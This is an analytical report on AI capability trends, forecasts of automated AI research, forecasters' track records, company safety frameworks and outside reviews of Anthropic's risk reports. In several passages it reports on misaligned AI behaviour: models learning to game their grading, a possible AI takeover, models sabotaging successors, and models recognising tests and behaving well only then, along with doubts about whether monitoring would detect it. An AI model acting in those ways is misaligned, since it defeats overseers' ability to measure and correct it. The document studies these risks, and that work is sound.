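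The gap is large in the companies' own data. An agent that succeeds at 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two and a half hours, whereas METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success and reports that the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted Epoch AI's index scores into horizons rather than measuring them directly, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is too many to explain by uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans.

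Part of the difference may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's professionals are new to the project they are working on, much like a new hire. OpenAI's researchers know their code well and may finish in two hours a task that would take a newcomer a day. The same task would then count as shorter at OpenAI than on METR's scale.

The best evidence on practical ability in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. By then, models had beaten experts on AISI's biology questions.

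The trial doesn't prove that the models were no help. If the two groups were equal in size and half of the unaided novices completed a task, a trial of 153 people could reliably detect an improvement only if about 72 percent of the aided group completed it. A rise to 60 percent would probably have gone unnoticed, even though it would matter to a government worried about biological weapons.

The trial's result was also becoming outdated when it appeared. Between June 2025 and early February 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by almost 9 points, and by June 2026 it had risen by another 6. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025, for which Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their biology safeguards as a precaution, may have been below the threshold for helping novices, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

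### Judging how near a threshold is

To estimate how much time it has, a company needs to know how fast capabilities are improving and how far they are from the threshold. The pace is better known than the distance. Since late 2024, time horizons for software and cybersecurity tasks have doubled about every four to five months at 80 percent success, and METR's figures at 50 percent success suggest a pace at least as fast. Planning around the original seven-month doubling time would now be hard to justify.

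The distance to a threshold is far less certain. Benchmarks can make a model look closer than it is, as the novice trial and OpenAI's internal figures suggest, while token limits and saturated tests can make it look further away. How much to correct for these errors also depends on the threat. Many cyberattacks resemble a benchmark because the attacker can see at once whether the break-in worked, but growing a virus takes manual skill and long waits for a result. A company could reasonably treat a high cyber score as a sign that real danger is near and still want laboratory evidence before concluding the same in biology.

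| Measure | Period | Doubling time or change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 50% success (METR) | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| Software tasks, 50% success (METR) | From 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days; 165 days on older tasks |
| Software tasks, 50% success (METR) | From 2024 | 89 days | 109 days on older tasks |
| Software tasks, 80% success (AISI, from METR's data) | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 4.0 months with Mythos Preview |
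| Cyber tasks, 80% success (AISI) | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 months if any one model is left out; two later models well above trend |
| General capability index, reasoning models (Epoch AI) | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 points a year | Next model likely to fall between 3 points below and 5 above the trend |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | About 5% to 97.6% | Too close to the ceiling to show further gains |
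| Research and development led by Claude (Anthropic) | February to August 2026 | Under 1% to 26% | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Unaided success on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours (OpenAI) | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | Staff choose the tasks, and the mix may have changed |

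## What forecasters expect, and how their forecasts have fared

To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster also has to judge how far away a threshold is and whether the pace will hold. Forecasters disagree on both points. Their published dates for very capable AI run from 2027 to 2050, partly because they often define it differently and so forecast different events.

### Extending a trend

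Forecasters used to predict when AI research would be automated by extending the trend in task time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon a model needs before it can replace a company's engineers. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The group's milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

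In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *u*₀ is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The part of the uplift above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

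Other inputs change the date considerably. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which gives late 2027. A current uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, gives spring 2030. The staff surveys are weak evidence because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool.

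Forecasts based on time horizons leave even more room for disagreement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examined an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, which relied on time horizons. One setting in that model determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes less progress than the one before. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model, which doesn't separate research judgement from software engineering, predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research in about 2032.

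### Simulating research that speeds itself up

An extended trend leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's full model includes it, in roughly these steps:

1. Engineers and AI agents together supply coding labour, and more capable AI supplies more of it.
2. Extra labour improves training methods faster. Better methods and more computing power produce more capable AI.
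3. More capable AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks, which adds labour again.
4. Once AI can do all the coding, better "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, speeds up progress further.

The forecasters run the simulation many times with different inputs and look at the spread of dates. They assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so their dates don't allow for a pause or a restrictive law.

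In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50 percent. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This threshold is close to Anthropic's test of replacing all its research staff and to Google's higher critical level.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the likely date to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

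Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and the other simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In the forecasters' simulation, the median date was February 2027 among runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and later among those that also matched a smaller speedup in May. All the forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 between 35 and 65 percent.

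The filtered result deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations. The filter discards more than 96 percent of the runs on the August inputs, and the forecasters could not establish why their model had gone wrong. The case for revising the forecast also depends heavily on one METR assessment, whose range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3 times. That case would be far weaker if the speedup were 1.3 times.

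AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), almost all the forecasters it tracks moved their dates later during 2025, but all those who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

### What experts and superforecasters expect

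The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. Panellists had to say when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a commercial AI system must do two things:

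- outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job
- cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. After accounting for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the experts' overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent, and their median year falls in the late 2050s.

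Anthropic uses the same cost limit in its test for automated research, but the survey's event is much broader. AI might be able to replace every researcher at Anthropic without being able to do a lawyer's job well. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2028 and the survey's event in 2050, if they also thought automated research would take decades to produce the other abilities that event requires. The definitions explain much less of the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work, because those two events are similar. The forecasters disagree about the timing by more than 20 years.

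In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute turned to forecasts of harm. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies roughly a 16 to 18 percent chance overall by that date. California's definition of a catastrophe uses about the same death toll but a damage threshold 100 times lower. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

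The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, or $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. That 52 percent difference is modest, given that AI in the rapid scenario can match or surpass the best humans.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median 0.3 percent chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

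### Prediction platforms

A prediction platform combines probabilities from many people, who revise them as news arrives. Platforms work best for narrow, near-term events, because someone has to rule on the outcome. For example, users of the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a final probability of 4 percent that a state would carry out a disruptive AI cyberattack by July 2026, and none did. Data theft alone didn't count, nor did blocked attacks.

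This result is little evidence of the users' skill, since an event given a 4 percent chance should fail to occur 24 times in 25. It is also little evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold, because under OpenAI's framework a model does so when it becomes able to carry out an attack, whether or not anyone uses it for one.

### The companies' own dates

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 date is a target for OpenAI's staff rather than a neutral forecast, but it shows when the company might need the safeguards for its Critical level, which a superhuman research agent would reach.

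Anthropic published an earlier date. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that at least matched those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research was sceptical. By December 2026, Anthropic's description fitted some kinds of work much better than others. AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but its designs for new AI evaluations were still useless, according to METR's researchers.

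In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could design and train its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public a few days earlier. A company preparing to sell shares gains if investors believe its products will soon be extremely powerful, which is a reason to check its forecasts against other evidence, but not to assume they are wrong.

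| Event | Forecaster | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo's inputs, August 2026 | About May 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's goal | March 2028 |
| 99% of AI research automated | METR, February 2026 | About 2032 |
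| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Surveyed experts; superforecasters | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Surveyed experts; superforecasters | 62%; 70% by 2050 |
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Biology and biosecurity experts | 0.3% in 2028 |

### Forecasts of test scores were mostly too slow

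The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions with known answers. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate progress in every technology.

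Open Philanthropy examined an earlier prize tournament on the platform Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks there too.

People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, who predicted five benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a set of machine-learning problems, 7 points too high on a software test, and about 13 points too low on a test of everyday computer use. The largest miss was on a set of hacking challenges, where they expected 62 percent and the best model scored 82. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend, while others expected companies not to publish high scores.

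Longer-range forecasts proved wrong sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the score is noisy.

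Something similar happened with forecasts of time horizons in spring 2026. The best model could then complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' prediction implies a doubling time of about seven months, the pace METR had first measured for 2019 to 2025. At the newer pace of four to five months, they would have predicted 5 to 6.5 hours.

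The same experts forecast an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and superforecasters forecast it in 2028. If the horizon grew at the newer pace from 3.1 hours in May, it would reach eight hours by about the end of 2026.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives one reason for such errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also expected benchmark scores to rise by equal numbers of percentage points, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

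Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

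Company leaders are the main group that has predicted too much too soon. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small site that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September, and only one had come true. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 was among the misses. Todd judges leaders less harshly, finding that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. The two findings are compatible because the ledger marks a prediction as wrong even if it comes true soon after the deadline. If longer forecasts also took one to three times as long as expected, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030.

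### Forecasts of thresholds and practical effects

The forecasters in the 2025 survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk levels that year, under the 2023 version of its framework. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average squared error was 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to judge skill, but the results give no sign that outsiders can predict when a company will declare a threshold met.

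Epoch AI counts the weapons forecast as an underestimate of the danger, which may be too harsh. OpenAI raised the biology level as a precaution, so the forecasters may have correctly predicted what the models could do but not how OpenAI would classify them.

Forecasts about AI in biology have erred in both directions. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the opposite error among 77 forecasters who predicted the results of the trial with 153 laboratory novices. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks, and 12 percent of those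 with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 percent (4 of 77 novices) and 6.6 percent (5 of 76).

Virologists were furthest off. Their median forecast was that 40 percent of novices with AI would succeed, while superforecasters expected 16 percent. Although the groups were small, knowing the subject didn't help, perhaps because experts forget how hard laboratory work is for beginners. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

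The surveys' results are also inconsistent. In the first study, the median expert said that the annual risk of a large epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI did match them, but the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later in 2025 still put the risk at 0.3 percent, and lowered it to 0.2 percent after learning the trial's results. The two surveys involved different people and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. Even so, a company should be wary of basing a threshold on what experts say they would conclude from a future test result.

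Forecasts of economic effects have a mixed record. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, almost double the median forecast of $16 billion. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total economic output or employment by late 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on hacking challenges, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
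| Score on a software test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| 33% on a hard programming test | End of 2030 | Around the end of 2025 | About five years too late |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Too low |
| AI matches top virologists on a test | After 2030 | April 2025 | More than five years too late |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |
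| Novices with AI who complete core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | About five times too high |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | About half the true figure |

*AI 2027* predicts both capabilities and effects, and some of its predictions can now be checked. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, the estimate had risen to 70 to 90 percent. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the February figure came mostly from benchmarks and data centres, while the estimated speedup of research from AI was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. That was a good objection at the time, but by November, if METR's estimate is right, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as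 the scenario had predicted for five months later.

### How quickly capability becomes impact

Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The concern is that companies reward models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If a model learns to game its grading while it is becoming able to run AI research, the danger could arise inside a company before the model has any noticeable effect on the economy.

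Most surveyed experts see a much lower risk. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 1 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Christiano gave no number, and a takeover need not kill so many people, but the gap is still very wide. The surveys don't settle who is right. In the 2022 tournament, accurate short-term forecasters did not tend toward any particular view on the long-term risk of catastrophe.

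Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

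Much of the record supports them. Forecasters underestimated scores on tests with checkable answers and overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Companies' revenue is evidence against them, because customers adopted AI faster than even enthusiasts expected. Governments also moved sooner than the surveyed experts predicted. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. By December 2026, the US was already vetting models before release.

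The argument is weakest for threats that require the least organizational change. An attacker with a capable model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AI companies can also adopt their own models within days, and they have a strong incentive to.

It is less clear whether research itself has slow steps that AI can't remove. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect full automation and others who see AI as an ordinary extension of existing research software. Participants disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but concluded that automated research could cause major strategic surprise. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict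 the social effects of several hypothetical accelerations, in order to find where such disagreements lie.

### The review interval that each view would justify

Suppose a planner wants at least two reviews of a framework before work on safeguards has to start. If the danger is *T* months away and the safeguards take *P* months, the longest acceptable review interval is (*T* − *P*) / 2 months. The table counts from December 2026. It uses the middle of Christiano's three-year period and, for the surveyed experts, the year by which they put the chance of the event at 25 percent, assuming it happens this century. A planner who used the median instead would have a 50 percent chance of being late.

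| View | Date used | Review interval with 6 months of preparation | With 24 months of preparation | What the plan must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | September 2027 | 6 weeks | Already too late | AI that outperforms all human researchers, and what it builds next |
| OpenAI's goal | March 2028 | 4 to 5 months | Already too late | AI that does research alone |
| Christiano | May 2028 | 5 to 6 months | Already too late | AI that games its training and takes control |
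| Surveyed experts | Mid-2039 | 6 years | About 5 years | AI that outperforms professionals in every office job |

Even someone who accepts the experts' dates would be unwise to use the six-year interval, because the same panel's forecast for the end of 2026 had almost come true before the survey closed. The interval would also leave out narrower dangers, such as cyberattacks, that don't depend on AI mastering every occupation.

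Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give no date to use in the formula. Their view would justify planning a decade or more ahead for institutional reform and for society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A yearly review might be enough for that work. But they also expect rapid progress in capabilities, so their argument is no reason for a company to test its models less often.

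For someone who expects automated research soon, changes in the forecasts matter as well as the dates. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved forward by about a year or more in the spring of 2026 and again in November. A company that took its planning date from them at a yearly review in January would have spent most of the year working towards a date that Kokotajlo had abandoned. It could avoid this by reviewing its framework whenever a forecast it relies on moves by more than the time it needs to prepare its safeguards.

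## What outside reviewers found, and the dispute over planning far ahead

A company that updates its framework whenever a forecast changes is still judging its own work. Outside expert panels have also graded many companies, using mostly public evidence, and METR has examined Anthropic's risk reports in detail.

### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts on AI research and governance graded nine companies from A to F. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, first collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents but also from a survey that five companies answered. The experts graded the domains closest to their own fields against fixed standards, so every company could have earned an A. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains.

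| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The overall grade barely measures how far ahead a company looks. None of the 37 indicators covers warning time, the size of a safety buffer, the review interval or the quality of a company's forecasts. Four of the six domains, which make up two-thirds of the overall grade, concern a company's current tests, conduct, governance and openness. A company could score well in all four without a plan for next year's models.

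The safety frameworks domain comes closer, with four indicators that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. The institute took this scheme from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes a ranking of the frameworks, but the panel did its own scoring. Reviewers found that thresholds rarely contain numbers, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute recommends measurable thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

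One reviewer criticised the companies for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly and not discussing how they chose them. This matters for unknown risks because a company that tests only for the dangers on its list will get no warning of others.

The existential safety domain is the only one specifically about future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above D+ in it. The panel found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored higher than the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic has the best grade for its framework but a near-failing grade for its readiness for the systems that the framework's highest thresholds describe.

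The panel also identified a problem with the timing of outside testing. Only OpenAI disclosed when this testing took place relative to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Those tests give no advance warning of dangers that can arise inside the company, such as a model sabotaging its successors. No company had run trials with human participants on the flagship models the institute selected, so the best evidence on biological risk concerned older models.

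Reviewers' harshest finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The evidence for erosion is good, but Anthropic can't have started all of it, because OpenAI added its clause about less careful competitors ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

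The grades have other limits. The institute couldn't verify what companies told it, and it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Mistral's F for its framework partly reflects the reliance on public documents. Mistral signed the EU Code of Practice, so it may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's July policy and OpenAI's decision that Astra was at the Critical level.

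### METR's review of the misalignment report

A risk report gives reviewers more to examine than a framework does, because the company has to argue that particular models are safe. METR has reviewed such arguments since 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

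A year later the models were far more capable, and Anthropic rated the risk as low instead of very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its July models, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

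This review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing. Still, the public cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a much harsher review to be published.

### Why a case based on limited capability expires

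Anthropic's August report bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Three more concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how much harm would follow. Two concern whether safeguards would stop a misaligned model, and the last two cover the completeness of the analysis and the danger that someone misaligns a model on purpose. One layer could fail without disaster if all of them were strong, but if METR is right, the argument depends mostly on the first claim.

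Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is misaligned in a way that leads it to try, and gets past the safeguards. The risk is then

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(able) × *P*(tries, if able) × *P*(safeguards fail, if it tries)

With made-up values of 1, 10 and 50 percent, the risk is 0.05 percent. If the next model's chance of being able is 80 percent instead of 1 percent, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 4 percent, 80 times as high. It may rise further, because a more capable model is probably also better at getting past safeguards.

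Anthropic's normal work makes this safety argument go out of date. The company tries to make each model more capable than the last, and each success removes some of the reason for thinking its models are safe.

Such a case therefore needs an expiry date, or a capability level beyond which it no longer applies. Anthropic included something like this in 2025, when it specified which future models its argument would cover. If models would have to become four times as capable before they could cause a catastrophe, and capabilities double every four months, the case would last eight months. Nobody has measured the real margin, and it shrinks while reviewers work. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days after 15 July, the date of the models that the report covers. A capability that doubles every four months grows 1.7-fold in that time.

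The margin could also disappear suddenly. Anthropic lists two relevant limitations of its analysis: capabilities and tendencies might change abruptly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found in November. The case could therefore stop holding without anyone noticing, so METR's doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk matters more than its agreement that the risk was low in July.

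### Automated research: a threshold that models may have crossed unnoticed

This may already have happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, although METR still considered the risk of catastrophe low.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed in May but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research.

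METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This is sensible evidence about a model already in use, but a company can't collect it before deciding whether to release the model.

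METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic announced five days later that it had met its threshold for automated research. If METR's suspicion is correct, at least 118 days passed between the crossing and the announcement, almost long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to double. That delay would use up part of the company's safety buffer, as a gap between two tests does. Frequent testing would not have shortened it, because the difficulty was in interpreting the evidence.

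### What version 3 changed

Critics of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy think more detailed rules, written earlier and kept, would protect people better than reports and reviews. Its defenders think such rules had already begun to do harm.

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), note that Anthropic's old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond its models' current abilities, although the company never clearly defined the more advanced standards. The new policy covers only the next level, because Anthropic considers it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for more distant ones.

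Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold for AI research, which a model would have reached once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now recommends that the whole industry make a similar case at a higher threshold.

Anthropic also changed the starting point for its future safeguards. Under the old policy, it began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now begins with less demanding safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so too, or if it has a clear lead. The result could be the same if every company is careful. In a race, however, Anthropic previously had to justify doing less, whereas now it can wait for competitors to do more first.

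Even the old promise had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which by 2026 was a normal part of competition.

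### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His best example is the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping novices make biological weapons. Researchers built the filters, but keeping them working also required product teams, sales staff and outside partners, all with other priorities. The policy made the filters a declared company goal, so people across Anthropic made time for them.

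The next level of security, against state-backed attackers, had the opposite effect. Staff saw no way to reach it in time, so they could either pursue ideas that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline was far away. Karnofsky compares this to running, where someone trying to beat a personal record will run faster than someone trying to beat the world record. He also worries that the level-3 standard drew attention away from routine security and toward a few prominent measures, such as limits on how quickly data can leave the company's network.

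Karnofsky's more troubling point is that the old policy discouraged honest risk assessment. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, at great cost, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were below the line. He doesn't think staff gave in to it, but assessments will eventually become less honest if a policy punishes the company for honest results.

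He also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone else. If a company stopped work while its evidence was inconclusive, as Anthropic's was on biology after May 2025, it might seem to have raised a false alarm, which would make the next warning less credible.

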